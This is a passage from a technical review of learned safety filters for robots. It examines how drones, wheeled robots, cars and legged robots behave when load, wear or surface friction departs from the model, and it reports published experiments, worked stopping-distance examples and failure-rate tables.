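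Engineers can also design a learned filter for a range of masses instead of adapting it. *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2021) does this for a simulated quadrotor with an uncertain load, testing it with masses drawn at random between 1.0 and 1.5. The learned function violated its required condition in places, though only by tiny amounts. Such a filter must always allow for the heaviest load. In the table above, a filter that has to stop a 1.5 kg drone from 3 m/s must intervene 1.27 m above the floor, even when the drone is empty and needs only 0.44 m. The filter also offers no protection if someone attaches a heavier load than the range allows.

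*How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (2023) describes flights in which a learned filter kept two quadrotors from colliding with Spot, Boston Dynamics' walking robot, which was used as a moving obstacle. The paper warns that errors in the dynamics model may make the filter unsafe on a real machine, but says this was not a major issue in the tests. The load did not change in the reported flights. There seems to be no published hardware test in which a drone with a learned filter carried an unfamiliar load and then broke a safety limit.

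### Batteries, motors and wheels

Slow changes affect the same quantities. As a battery drains, its voltage falls and the motors turn more slowly for the same command. If the engineers in the fan experiment measured their drone's thrust with a full battery, the thrust constant in their model was too high later in the flight. Heat has a similar effect, because a hot motor has higher electrical resistance and delivers less torque at the same voltage.

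A drone that measures its motor speeds can raise the power to make up for a weak battery. Ordinary flight then matches the model again, but the maximum thrust, which the drone needs only in an emergency, is still lower. If the example drone's maximum thrust drops from 20 N to 18 N, its stopping distance without a load grows from 0.44 m to 0.55 m. With the 0.3 kg load and the same reduced thrust, it needs 1.11 m.

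The longest-running evidence on wheeled robots comes from the Robotarium, a Georgia Institute of Technology laboratory where outside users run experiments on small robots over the internet. A barrier-function filter alters users' commands to prevent collisions. In *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt, 2019), 22 robots repeatedly crossed a circle to the opposite side. With the standard filter, they violated the distance limit for a total of 138 seconds. With a filter that allowed for an error of up to 5 radians per second in each wheel's speed, out of a top speed of 25, they never violated it.

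The standard filter's model was hand-written, so its collisions do not count as failures of a learned filter. Emam and colleagues blame slipping wheels and lost network messages and do not mention wear. The margin they added would also have hidden a fair amount of wear. If the wheels' 16 mm radius shrank by half a millimetre, the robot would move about 3% more slowly, which at top speed equals an error of 0.8 radians per second.

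Two years later the group replaced the fixed margin with a learned one. In *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation*, Emam, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021) argue that disturbances such as degrading motors and hardware make a failure almost certain over a long enough time unless engineers address them. They fitted Gaussian processes to data from the robots and used the 95% interval in the filter. Seven robots then crossed the circle repeatedly for 30 minutes. The learned filter had no violations, while the standard filter had its first after five crossings. The robots were also much slower with the learned filter, completing 42 crossings against 82 with the standard one. Part of the gap came from three unusually long crossings, which the team thinks were due to network delays.

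Despite the title, the experiment does not test drift. The run lasted half an hour, which is too short to wear out a motor, and the team recorded the training data beforehand. The method also assumes that the disturbance does not change over time, and the paper leaves changing disturbances to future work. In another experiment, the software cut the robots' commands to 80% in one quarter of the arena. This resembles weak motors, and the filter learned it without a collision. Unlike motor wear, however, the effect was limited to one area and did not get worse over time.

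Sudden damage has received more attention. *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a small six-legged robot whose learned model, trained to adapt from little data, adjusted during a run to the loss of a leg and to loads the robot had to pull. The researchers scored the robot on how well it followed a path, so this is again evidence about a model rather than a filter.

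The record therefore appears to contain no violation that anyone has traced to slow drift in a learned safety filter's model. This is weak evidence that drift is harmless, because few experiments could have revealed any harm. Wear takes days or months to build up, and the tests above lasted between eight seconds and half an hour. Small drones land to change batteries after a few minutes, and careful laboratories recalibrate their robots between runs. Changing a robot's mass at a chosen moment, or scaling down its commands in software, is also far easier than waiting for its gears to loosen.

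Even if a worn robot crashed, the cause would be hard to establish. The Robotarium team attributed their collisions to network delay, model error and wheel slip, but did not measure how much each contributed. To attribute a crash to drift, engineers would need to run the same filter in the same situations on the robot when new and when worn.

### The trouble with continual updating

It is hard to keep a robot's model accurate by continuing to train it as the robot changes, because old data describe the robot as it was before it changed, and new data cover only what it has done recently.

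Jiahao and colleagues' software discards much of its old data. It trains a small new network on each batch, freezes the earlier networks, gives them less weight and drops the oldest when there are more than three. It also throws away any batch recorded partly under an old controller and partly under its replacement. Long batches delay the update, but short ones contain so little data that the network may fit the noise. *LBA-CBF* has the same tradeoff when it ranks its candidate models. Using a single time step made the ranking sensitive to noise, while longer windows kept more data from before the change.

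Discarding old data works well for path following because recent data cover the kind of flying the drone is about to do. Saviolo and colleagues defend it by arguing that a continually updated model only needs to be accurate near the states where the robot is operating. This is not enough for a safety filter, which has to predict emergency manoeuvres that the robot may not have made for weeks.

The filter also makes the data less varied. A barrier function slows the robot as it approaches a limit, so the recordings contain gentle approaches and few hard stops. With a switching filter, the recordings do include full-thrust braking, but only from the border of the current safe set. At the Robotarium, the software had to discard measurements in which the commanded speed was zero, because a robot that isn't trying to move yields no information about its motors. A filter that often stops the robots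 therefore leaves less useful data.

Data from a narrow range of flight conditions can fit several explanations. In a steady hover, a 0.3 kg load and a steady downward wind force of 2.9 N produce identical measurements, because both require 12.7 N of thrust, so more hovering will not reveal which is present. At full thrust, however, the drone can brake at 7.3 m/s² in the wind but only 5.6 m/s² with the load. If the software adjusts a few parameters to match the hover, it also changes its predictions for full thrust, where it has no recent measurements to check them against.

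One response is to collect the missing data on purpose. In the experiment with the weakened quarter of the arena, the robots drove to the places where the Gaussian processes were least certain. The filter stayed on, with a wide error interval until the first 50 measurements had arrived, and the robots didn't collide. Saviolo and colleagues object that this kind of exploration is impractical for drones, because their conditions change so quickly that the exploring would never finish. Both positions fit the evidence, since the disturbance at the Robotarium didn't change. The objection applies less to slow drift, because a drone could climb briefly at full thrust before each job, at a safe height, and directly measure how much thrust it has left.

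Another response is to apply the barrier condition to every candidate model whose recent error is close to the lowest, as *LBA-CBF* can do, because the model that best fits past data is not always the one that matters for the limit. In the hover example, the filter would consider both the load and the wind, so it would have to allow for the weaker braking of the loaded drone. In simulation, the median closest distance to an obstacle grew from 16.7 cm with the single best model to 26.7 cm with the widest selection tested. The engineer has to choose how wide the selection is. The hardware flights used only the single best model.

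Updating the model also does not update everything computed from the old one. In a reachability filter, the safety value function and the fallback policy still come from the old model. If the software corrects the mass only in the run-time prediction, the filter predicts the next state correctly but looks up that state's safety value in a table computed for the lighter drone. Recomputing the table takes too long for a falling drone, even with the faster method of Herbert and colleagues.

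## Vehicles on surfaces their learned model had not seen

Like an overloaded drone, a car on a wet road slows less under full braking than its model predicts. The car itself has not changed, and the driver may notice nothing until the first hard stop. The tyres' friction coefficient, $\mu$, limits the braking. It is the largest horizontal force a tyre can produce divided by the load on it, and it depends on the road surface and on the tyre's rubber, wear and temperature. A car with all four tyres at their friction limit brakes at about $\mu g$, which is 8 m/s² for a coefficient of 0.82 and 4 m/s² for 0.41.

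### Tyre force and slip

A tyre produces horizontal force only when it slips a little. In braking, the wheel turns slightly slower than the road passes under it. In cornering, the wheel points a few degrees away from its direction of travel, and this difference is called the slip angle. At small slip, the force grows almost in proportion to the slip. At larger slip, part of the rubber touching the road starts to slide and the force grows more slowly. *Autonomous Drifting with 3 Minutes of Data via Learned Tire Models* (Djeumou, Goh and colleagues, 2023) describes this relationship as an S-shaped curve. The force peaks at no more than $\mu$ times the load, then falls as slip increases further.

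The brush model, a common approximation that treats the tread as a row of elastic bristles, gives the sideways force $F_y$ as

$$\frac{F_y}{F_z} = \mu\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{c\tan\alpha}{3\mu}\right)^3\right],$$

where $F_z$ is the load, $\alpha$ is the slip angle and $c$ is the tyre's stiffness. The formula holds until $c\tan\alpha$ reaches $3\mu$. After that the whole contact area slides and the ratio stays at $\mu$, so this model leaves out the fall after the peak. The table gives the ratio for a stiffness of 12 per radian on two surfaces, together with the value that a straight line fitted at small slip would predict.

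| Slip angle | $\mu = 0.8$ | $\mu = 0.4$ | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1° | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 4° | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| 8° | 0.78 | 0.40 | 1.69 |

A driver who corners gently, at up to 0.2 g, stays near 1° of slip angle on both surfaces. The recorded forces differ by less than 10%, and a change in load or tyre pressure could hide that difference. Recordings of gentle braking don't help either, because a driver who always brakes at 2 m/s² produces the same deceleration on both surfaces. A model fitted to such data can be accurate on every recorded point and still be wrong by a factor of two about the hardest possible stop, because the data contain no measurement of the peak tyre force.

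*BayesRace* (2020) fitted Gaussian processes to laps driven by a simple path-following controller, then used the model in a racing controller. More data from the path-following controller would not have helped, but adding the data from one lap of racing reduced the model's uncertainty in most parts of the track.

### A braking filter on a slippery road

Suppose that a filter has learned from hard stops on dry asphalt that the car can brake at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s the car then needs $20^2/(2\cdot 8) = 25$ m to stop, so the filter lets the task policy drive until an obstacle is 25 m away and only then brakes fully. On a surface that allows 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m. It covers the 25 m and strikes the obstacle at

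$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2\cdot 4\cdot 25} \approx 14\ \text{m/s}.$$

The filter intervened 1.25 seconds after the last moment for a safe stop, and it approved every action during that time. As soon as the brakes were on, the car's sensors showed that it was slowing at 4 m/s² instead of 8. The software could have corrected its model at once, but by then no action could prevent the collision. A drone descending into a fan's airflow gets some warning from the growing disturbance, but a car cruising onto a wet patch at constant speed gets almost no warning because cruising uses so little of the tyre's force.

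If the error went the other way, and the filter assumed braking at 4 m/s² on a road that allows 8, a car stopping in a straight line would only brake earlier than it had to. In a corner, underestimating the grip can also be dangerous.

### Cases with an active filter

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, measured how a wrong friction value affects a filter that keeps a car inside a corridor. Their dynamics model consists of physics equations with brush-type tyres. It has eight state variables, too many to compute the safety value function on a grid, so they trained a neural network to approximate it. The network takes the assumed friction and the shape of the road ahead as inputs. At each cycle, the filter tries 129 candidate commands, keeps those for which the predicted value stays high enough, and uses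 the one closest to the driver's command. If none qualifies, a learned recovery policy takes over.

In simulation, they paired the filter with a deliberately badly tuned controller that left the corridor in every run without it. They then varied the true friction and the assumed friction separately, with 30 runs for each of 81 combinations. When the two values matched, the car stayed inside every time. Errors of up to about 0.10 also did no harm, but larger ones did:

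| True friction | Assumed friction | Runs that left the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.92 | 0.62 or 1.22 | about 90% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |

When the assumed friction was too high, the filter overestimated the car's safety margin and intervened less. When it was too low, the filter intervened more, but the car still left the corridor. Sahin and colleagues attribute this to the filter's cautious commands. A likely mechanism is that a steering correction sized for a slippery road turns a car with good grip more sharply than the filter predicts. On a slippery road, overestimating the grip was much worse than underestimating it.

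They also trained a value function only for a friction coefficient of 0.92. With the filter based on it, the car left the corridor in every run at 0.6 and 0.4.

These tests used a physics-based tyre model, and both the car and the violations were simulated, so the results do not meet the strict definition of a documented failure. They do measure how quickly a filter's protection disappears as friction moves away from the assumed value, and in more detail than any other experiment discussed so far.

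The same team then tested the filter on a full-size electric car at a closed site. A professional driver tried to leave the corridor at speeds up to 20.8 m/s and accelerations close to 1 g. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time, and the car stayed inside the corridor in every session. In some sessions the engineers set the assumed friction to 0.80, 0.85 or 1.00, although the surface's actual friction was 0.92. These errors were within or close to the range that was harmless in simulation, and the team did not try 0.72 or 1.12, where the simulated failures began. The measured accelerations also differed from the model's predicted limits by up to 3.2 m/s² in one direction. The filter therefore worked despite real model error, but the pavement was dry throughout, so the tests did not cover an unfamiliar surface.

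*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) tested a predictive filter on a 1:28-scale car on a track 80 cm wide. The filter searched 80 times a second for a plan that would keep the car on the track for the next 0.75 seconds and end near the centre line. It kept the car on the track when a person with a joystick deliberately failed to steer around corners and swerved towards the wall. It also kept the car on the track while a neural network learned to drive by imitating an expert controller. The filter had to correct the network often in the first round of training and hardly at all by the fifth.

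The tyre curve in that filter has fixed constants, and its equations include no disturbance term, so the safety argument holds only if the tyres behave as modelled. Tearle and colleagues report no test on another surface. The filter may also accept a plan that breaks the track limits. On a slipperier floor, every plan available mid-corner would sometimes leave the track, and the filter would then choose the one that leaves it by the least.

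Nobody appears to have published a test in which a real vehicle using a safety filter fitted to recorded data left the road on an unfamiliar surface. The evidence from real vehicles on changed surfaces comes from controllers without a filter.

### Learned controllers without a filter

The most thorough experiments used AutoRally, a 1:5-scale autonomous car from Georgia Tech. In *Locally Weighted Regression Pseudo-Rehearsal for Online Learning of Vehicle Dynamics* (2019), Williams, Goldfain and colleagues trained a neural network on data from a clean car on dry ground, then tested its predictions on mud. The mud reduced friction and stuck to the car, adding more than 10 kg to its normal 21 kg. An expert drove five laps, reaching speeds above 50 km/h and sliding at angles beyond 60°. The network's predictions had a mean squared error of 2.11, which fell to about 1.3 when the software kept training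 the network during the drive.

It is unclear how much of the 2.11 error came from the mud. The same paper reports an error of 0.79 for slow laps on an ordinary track but 3.18 for a day of fast autonomous driving, so driving style matters at least as much as the surface. Since a person was steering, the mud test cannot show whether a controller using the network would have crashed.

Williams and colleagues also tested what a network forgets during continual training. They updated it during 100 slow clockwise laps, then tested it on anticlockwise laps. Ordinary training raised the error on those laps from 0.67 to 0.97. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, where a network fits its recent data and gets worse on other data.

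In a simulation where the updated network controlled the car, ordinary training consistently led to failure after one lap, typically because the controller took a turn too fast and the car rolled over. The network that was never updated completed all ten laps despite its poor predictions. Its data came from a real car that had less grip than the simulated one, so its errors made the controller drive more slowly than necessary.

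Their remedy mixes synthetic data into each update. One statistical model generates inputs that cover the full range of manoeuvres in the original dataset. A second model, made of many local fits that can each change without affecting the others, supplies the matching outputs and keeps learning during the drive. The software reduces the influence of new data whenever that data would make the network worse on the synthetic examples. With this method the error on the anticlockwise laps was 0.53, and the simulated car finished all ten laps about 8% faster than with the fixed network.

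They also tested the method over a full day, with 18 km of autonomous driving spread over four and a half hours. The track dried out and lost grip, the batteries ran down and the tyres wore. Over the day, the fixed network's error was 3.18, while the updated network, which was driving the car, had an error of 2.54. This test involved longer exposure to gradual wear than any of the drone or Robotarium tests, but several things changed at once, so it does not show the effect of wear alone on a model.

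Several later comparisons end in a crash for the fixed model:

- In *LLA-MPC on Embedded Hardware* (2026), a car followed a path across several surfaces and an abrupt change in height. With a fixed model it drifted sideways and crashed after one lap, while a controller that ran thousands of candidate models in parallel completed more than six.
- *AD-MPCC* (2026) compares four racing controllers on a road whose friction varies between 0.7 and 1.2. Three crashed on the first slippery segment, where the friction was 0.75. One of these already adapted part of its model. The controller that adapted more of it finished the lap.
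- *Adaptive Planning and Control with Time-Varying Tire Models for Autonomous Racing* (2023) simulates a 1:43-scale car whose tyres change during the run. Without updates the car lost control on the third lap. Even with a good updated model, it went beyond its limits in the turns until the software also lowered the planned speeds.

None of these papers tests a safety filter, but the last case also applies to filters, because correcting the model is no use if the car is already going too fast for the corner.

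There is less evidence from full-size cars. Djeumou and colleagues made a modified Toyota Supra drift around a figure of eight, then changed the make of its rear tyres. With a hand-tuned tyre model, the typical distance from the planned path rose from 1.77 m to 2.02 m, and the safety driver ended the run on the new tyres early because the error was uncomfortable. With a learned model, the distance was 0.40 m on the old tyres and 0.27 m on the new ones, but they had retrained the model on three minutes of manual driving with the new tyres. Only the hand-tuned model was tested on unfamiliar tyres, so the experiment shows how quickly a learned model can be refitted, but not how it performs on new tyres without refitting.

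### Responses and their costs

The obvious response is to estimate friction while driving. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (2026) reviews controllers that do this with standard methods such as Kalman filters and use the estimate in their predictions. However, the peak of the tyre curve is hard to measure without coming near it. *Fusion of Heterogeneous Friction Estimates* (2021) explains that accurate estimates need tyre slip and describe only the road under the car, while a forward-looking camera can only sort the road ahead into rough classes. In its simulations, neither source was good enough alone, but combining them gave nearly optimal driving. A braking filter that relies only on tyre measurements would still allow the 25 m gap until the first wheel touched the ice.

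A second approach gives a neural network a short history of the car's motion and commands instead of an explicit friction value. *Leveraging ML for Vehicle Control in Academia and Industry* (Spielberg, 2022) describes such a network, trained on data from a dry Californian racetrack and an Arctic test site. According to The Robot Report, the training data also included 200,000 trajectories computed from physics. The network predicted the car's motion better than a physics model on both surfaces. The physics model did worst when Spielberg fitted it to both sets of data together, because its parameters became averages that suited neither. A controller based on the network later kept a car within 20 cm of its planned path while racing on ice.

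Both kinds of surface were in the training data, so these results show that a network can recognise a familiar surface from recent motion, but they are weaker evidence about surfaces missing from the data. *Smooth Model Predictive Path Integral Control without Smoothing* (2021) trained a network with a history input on 70 minutes of driving at seven friction values between 0.4 and 1.0, and the network also predicted well at values left out of the training set. But a history of gentle driving contains little information about the peak, so the network can be wrong about it just before an emergency stop.

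Spielberg's thesis, *Leveraging learning for vehicle control at the limits of handling* (2021), notes that the network predicts with complete certainty even in situations missing from its training data. The thesis proposes a second network that learns to estimate the model's uncertainty, so that the controller can avoid regions where the model is unreliable. This approach gives up some speed and depends on the uncertainty estimate being right.

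Engineers can instead build the known shape of the tyre curve into the model. The networks of Djeumou and colleagues can only produce S-shaped curves, and training penalises forces that exceed a rough estimate of the friction limit. This rules out implausible predictions like the one in the last column of the table above, where a straight line gives a sideways force of 1.69 times the load. It does not determine the peak force on a surface missing from the training data. The constraint can also reduce accuracy. In *Neural Network Tire Force Modeling for Automated Drifting*, Broadbent, Weber and colleagues (2024) used a network without a preset curve on a full-size drifting car, which followed the path much better than it did with a brush model when the front brakes were in use. *Adapting Generalist Vehicle Models for High-Speed MPC Across Terrains* (2026) fits a simple vehicle model to each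 terrain and uses it to generate synthetic data for high-slip driving, which real recordings contain too little of. The quality of those data depends on how well the simple model extrapolates.

The last option is to leave a margin for the worst surface. A filter that always assumes 4 m/s² would have prevented the collision in the braking example, but it would limit the car to 14 m/s wherever the visible gap is 25 m, even on dry roads where 20 m/s is safe. Sahin and colleagues tried a smaller margin, using the lowest safety value within 10% of the assumed friction. On familiar tracks, this slowed the car by 8% at a friction of 0.6 and by no more than 1% at the other values tested. However, the assumed friction was correct in that comparison, and a 10% band around 0.92 does not include a wet road at 0.6. Their results for a badly underestimated friction also mean that assuming the value for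 ice would not guarantee a safe filter in every corner.

Full-size racing teams use a version of this margin that shrinks as the car gathers evidence. *Mission Performance* (2026) describes software that raises the pace each lap on a fixed schedule to warm the tyres, and cuts it when stability measurements worsen or the tyre temperature drops. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026) describes a car with a tyre-temperature model and a map of the grip around the circuit, both based on testing. The team says these let the car go faster than its opponents on cool tyres. The method loses time in the opening laps and suits a circuit that the car drives repeatedly, whereas a road car usually meets a patch of ice only once and can't learn from earlier laps.

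## Walking robots whose safety filters were trained in simulation

A walking robot depends on the grip of each foot, and it can fall over as well as collide. Falls damage the robot, so engineers rarely record enough of them to fit a dynamics model. They usually train the filter in a physics simulator and then run it on the real robot. Differences between the simulator and the robot, called the sim-to-real gap, can then cause failures, as gaps in the data do for filters trained on recorded data. Most of these filters fall outside the strict definition of a documented failure because the simulator's equations are hand-written. But the networks trained in the simulator are learned, and they can also fail in unfamiliar conditions.

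### Training against a simulated opponent

The four-legged robots in *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) have 36 state variables, which describe the motion of the trunk and 12 motorised joints. A grid with only ten points per variable would have $10^{36}$ points.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore approximate the safety value function with reinforcement learning, extending a method from *ISAACS* (2022). Two neural networks play against each other in the simulator. One, the safety policy, controls the joints, and training rewards it for keeping the robot out of the failure set. The other chooses a disturbance, such as a push on the trunk, and training rewards it for making the robot fail. A third network, the critic, learns to estimate the value of each state, which satisfies

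$$V(x) = \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\;\min\Big\{\ell(x),\;\max\big\{m(x),\;V(\hat f(x,u,d))\big\}\Big\}.$$

As before, $\ell$ is negative in the failure set and $d$ is the disturbance. The new term $m$ is non-negative in a target set, here the stable stances that a known controller can hold indefinitely. The value is non-negative if the robot has not failed and either stands stably now or can move to a state with a non-negative value, whatever the opponent does. The software draws on a leaderboard of the most effective policies to keep the safety policy from preparing for only one kind of attack.

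While the robot walks, the gameplay filter simulates the proposed action followed by one match between the safety policy and the opponent. If the simulated robot loses, the filter blocks the action. One match is enough in principle, because a strategy that beats the strongest opponent would also beat any other. The filter in *ISAACS* instead bounded every state the robot could reach under any disturbance, and it overrode the task policy far more often than an exact reachability filter did. Simulating a single match avoids this conservatism, but it relies on the trained opponent being the strongest possible.

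### Why foot contact is hard to simulate

The force on a walking robot's foot is zero until the foot touches the ground, and it can then reach half the robot's weight within milliseconds. The air's force on a drone, by contrast, is always present and usually changes smoothly. A 15 kg robot trotting on two feet at a time carries about 74 N on each. If the ground is 1 cm lower than in the simulator and a foot descends at 0.5 m/s, it lands 20 ms late. The robot loses 1.5 N·s of support during the delay, which adds 0.1 m/s to its downward speed and tips it towards the foot that has not landed.

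Friction has a threshold too. Suppose each foot has to push sideways with 40 N. With a friction coefficient of 0.55, the ground can supply 41 N and the foot holds. With a coefficient of 0.50, it can supply only 37 N, so the foot slides and the robot's next step changes as well. A 10% error in the friction coefficient can therefore make a foot slide instead of hold.

The robot's sensors do little to make up for differences between simulation and the real world. The foot sensors on the Unitree Go2, a small commercial quadruped used in *MAGICS* (2024), detect only whether each foot is touching something. They can detect a late landing only after it has happened, and they do not measure friction.

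### Pushes and tugs

Nguyen and colleagues tested their filter on two different quadrupeds without further training on the real robots. People tugged at the robots, which also walked on terrain that the simulator did not include. The filter protected the robots better than the alternatives tested, and the team reports that it avoided the conservatism typical of robust predictive filters.

In *MAGICS*, a safety policy trained with a more stable version of the *ISAACS* game kept a Go2 on its feet for a full 25-second test while a person pulled at it with peak forces above 120 N, about 80% of the weight of a 15 kg robot. The policy trained with the older *ISAACS* method was less robust.

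The tugging result is strong evidence about forces but weaker evidence about the sim-to-real gap. A simulator can easily add a force to the trunk, so a tug resembles what the opponent did during training. A trained opponent also learns to pull at the worst moment in each stride, which a person is unlikely to do. The terrain tests are closer to a real distribution shift because the feet meet the ground at heights and times the simulator did not produce.

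### Falling after a successful landing

A filter can also fail because its training objective stops too early. In *Winning a Won Game*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested three filters on a simulated Go2 that had to jump across a 25 cm gap. They ran 1,000 episodes with each filter while a trained opponent pushed the robot's trunk with up to 30 N in any direction. The task policy was the same throughout and only walked towards the far side, so the filter had to produce the jump.

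| What the filter was trained to do | No failure | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach the far side without failing on the way | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reach the far side and remain safe there | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The filter trained only to avoid failure was not rewarded for keeping a crossing possible. In the example Oh and colleagues show, the robot ended up with its hind legs still on the starting side.

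The second filter often got the robot across and then let it fall, and about 28% of its crossings ended in failure. The reason is in the equation above. Once $m$ is non-negative, the inner maximum is too, so $V$ no longer depends on what happens next. This does no harm if the robot can hold every state in the target set, as in the gameplay filter. Here the target was an upright arrival near the ground on the far side, and the filter gave a good score even to arrivals that were too unstable to recover from.

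Oh and colleagues fixed this by first training a value function for staying safely on the far side. They then trained a second one for reaching the far side, counting a landing as a success if the first function's value there was non-negative and as a failure otherwise. With this filter, about 3% of the crossings ended in failure.

These tests did not involve a distribution shift, because the pushes stayed within the bound used in training. Even so, the best filter failed in 13% of the episodes. The paper's safety proof assumes exact value functions, but the ones used were learned. The real Go2 also completed the jump, though the paper gives no success rate for the hardware.

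### An oil-soaked tarp

The clearest test on a changed surface is about collisions rather than falls. In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) sent a Unitree Go1 quadruped through a maze of walls and round obstacles. In half the trials, they laid an oil-soaked tarp just before the first obstacle.

Lin and colleagues compared their own filter with Agile But Safe, a 2024 system by He, Zhang and colleagues. Agile But Safe consists of a fast running policy, a recovery policy and a network that decides when to switch between them, all trained in a simulator. It has no component that measures slip. Lin and colleagues' filter uses a much simpler model, which treats the robot as a point with a heading, a forward speed and a turning rate. Because the model has only three state variables, they could calculate exact value functions on a grid for 1,000 random arrangements of obstacles.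 They then trained a network to predict these values from a laser scan of the surroundings and a bound on the model's error. On the robot, the software estimates that bound from the last few seconds of motion.

Each combination had ten trials with the fast running policy. The table gives the number that ended in a collision.

| Filter | Normal floor | With the tarp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 |
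| Agile But Safe | 1 | 8 |
| Adaptive filter | 0 | 1 |

On the slippery tarp the robot drifted, and the Agile But Safe filter intervened too late. The filter missed the new mistakes that the running policy made there. It had made no difference on the normal floor either, so the result does not show that a working protection broke down. Lin and colleagues describe the tarp's friction only as very low, so it is unclear how far the friction was outside the simulator's range.

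Their simulations stayed inside that range. With normal friction and no load, the robot collided in 12% of 100 runs with Agile But Safe, 11% without a filter and 5% with the adaptive filter. Near the edges of the range, with extra or missing weight and unusual friction, it collided in 20% of runs with Agile But Safe, 25% without a filter and 9% with the adaptive filter.

The adaptive filter also did worse on the tarp. Lin and colleagues tested it with five controllers and recorded a combined 1 collision in 50 trials on the normal floor and 9 in 50 on the tarp. Without a filter, the same controllers collided 31 times on the normal floor and 48 times on the tarp. The nine collisions come closer to the strict definition than any case so far, because a real robot collided while a filter was active, the filter's error bound came from recorded motion, the surface had changed, and the same filter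 had rarely failed on the normal floor. However, there is no diagnosis of the individual collisions.

Lin and colleagues name several possible causes, including errors in the value network, disturbances larger than the estimated bound, and a delay before the bound reflects a new surface. The delay comes from how the software estimates the bound. It compares the robot's position with the position the model predicted from two seconds earlier, so when the robot has been on the tarp for 0.2 seconds, the comparison still covers mostly dry ground. The software then collects two seconds of these comparisons and discards the largest tenth and the smallest tenth as outliers. If the error is growing, the largest tenth comes from the newest 0.2 seconds, which contain the first evidence of the oil.

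The adaptive filter also slowed the robot. On the normal floor, it was active 64% of the time, and the robot averaged 0.94 m/s in its successful runs, against 1.67 m/s without a filter. The lower speed does not explain the whole benefit. In the hardest simulated setting, a version without the error estimate was slower than the adaptive filter, at 0.98 m/s against 1.22 m/s, but collided in 35% of the runs.

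### A simplified robot or a full simulation

Lin and colleagues used a three-variable model that leaves out the legs, so they could protect the robot from walls but not from falling or stepping on something. Nguyen and colleagues add that filters built on simplified models only cover motion near a normal walking gait and stop working when a push takes the robot far from it.

*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) compared three safety filters for the Go2 robot in a simulated area full of small objects such as phones, packages and cables. Two of them, a control barrier function and a reachability filter, treated the robot as a unicycle. The third ran a full-physics simulation of the whole robot three times a second, covering its next five footsteps. When that simulation predicted a collision, the filter tried 512 alternative sequences of foot positions in each of three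 rounds of search. The two unicycle filters changed the planned steps more and still led to more contact with the objects.

The robot still collided with objects under full physics. It touched an object in about 30 time steps per run, although the filter's own plans contained a violation in only about 8 planning steps. Part of this gap is an artefact of the different units, because one long contact covers many time steps. Most contacts happened when a leg brushed an object while swinging between two safe foot positions, or when the walking policy took extra steps on its own.

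More computation made the plans better and the walking worse. The table shows the best-performing version of the search, averaged over ten runs.

| Rounds of search | Computing time | Planning steps with a violation | Time steps in contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 ms | 12.8 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 259 ms | 9.1 | 28.6 |
| 6 | 639 ms | 6.5 | 45.8 |

The robot keeps walking while the search runs, so a plan that takes 639 ms to compute starts from a position the robot has already left. Shirwatkar and colleagues believe this trade-off between search time and an up-to-date starting position is fundamental to filters that plan in the background. The problem arose even without a sim-to-real gap, since the filter's predictions and the test ran in versions of the same simulator, with every object's position known exactly. Every run on a real Go2 succeeded, but all were on the same flat floor.

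### What training against the worst case covers

Nguyen and colleagues treat the bound on the opponent's disturbances as part of the robot's declared operating conditions, and say it can include friction, motor differences and sensor errors as well as pushes. A bound on forces also covers some contact errors indirectly. A foot that lands 20 ms late changes the robot's speed about as much as a 74 N downward push lasting 20 ms, so a policy trained to survive that push has some protection against uneven ground.

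Simulated forces are only a partial substitute for real ground conditions. A sliding foot changes where the robot can next support itself, and a push on the trunk does not reproduce this because it does not move the foot. If the simulator has only rigid ground, no opponent can produce mud that gives way under a foot or a cable that catches it, however large the permitted forces are.

Within the bound, the protection depends on how good the opponent is. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains its filters with the *MAGICS* method, describes the solution as local. Training stops improving when neither side gains from small changes to its own policy, so a quite different attack may still succeed.

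A wide error bound restricts a robot more on slippery ground. A 15 kg robot can resist a steady sideways push of up to 118 N on ground with a friction coefficient of 0.8, but only 59 N if the coefficient is 0.4. A filter that has to allow for 100 N on both surfaces will find no safe stance on the slippery one. Lin and colleagues saw a milder form of this in crowded spaces, where large error bounds made the robot stall. They attribute the stalling partly to treating every model error as if an adversary had chosen it.

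A bound on forces also doesn't protect against unfamiliar sensor readings. The adaptive filter was trained on laser scans of scenes with a few round obstacles and no walls. In narrow corridors, Lin and colleagues had to discard every reading outside a 90° cone in front of the robot. They think this was necessary because the scans looked unlike the training data. They also switched off a safety margin of 0.49 m, which they had set by conformal prediction on simulated scenes to allow for errors in the value network. In the hardest simulated setting, removing that margin raised the collision rate of the fast running policy from 9% to 19%.

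## A robot arm that spilled a bag of sweets it had not handled before

It is hard to simulate when sweets will slide out of an open bag, because that depends on how the bag folds and where the sweets lie. Nakamura and colleagues therefore fitted a world model to camera recordings and computed their safety filter inside it. They used the filter, usually called LatentSafe, on the simulated car described earlier and on a real robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The filter prevented many spills with the bag in its training data but failed with bags of M&Ms.

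### From camera images to a blocked motion

One camera sat on the arm's wrist and another faced the scene from the front. An encoder, a network that compresses images, turned their pictures into the latent state $z$. Nakamura and colleagues used an existing vision model, pretrained on a large collection of images, as the encoder.

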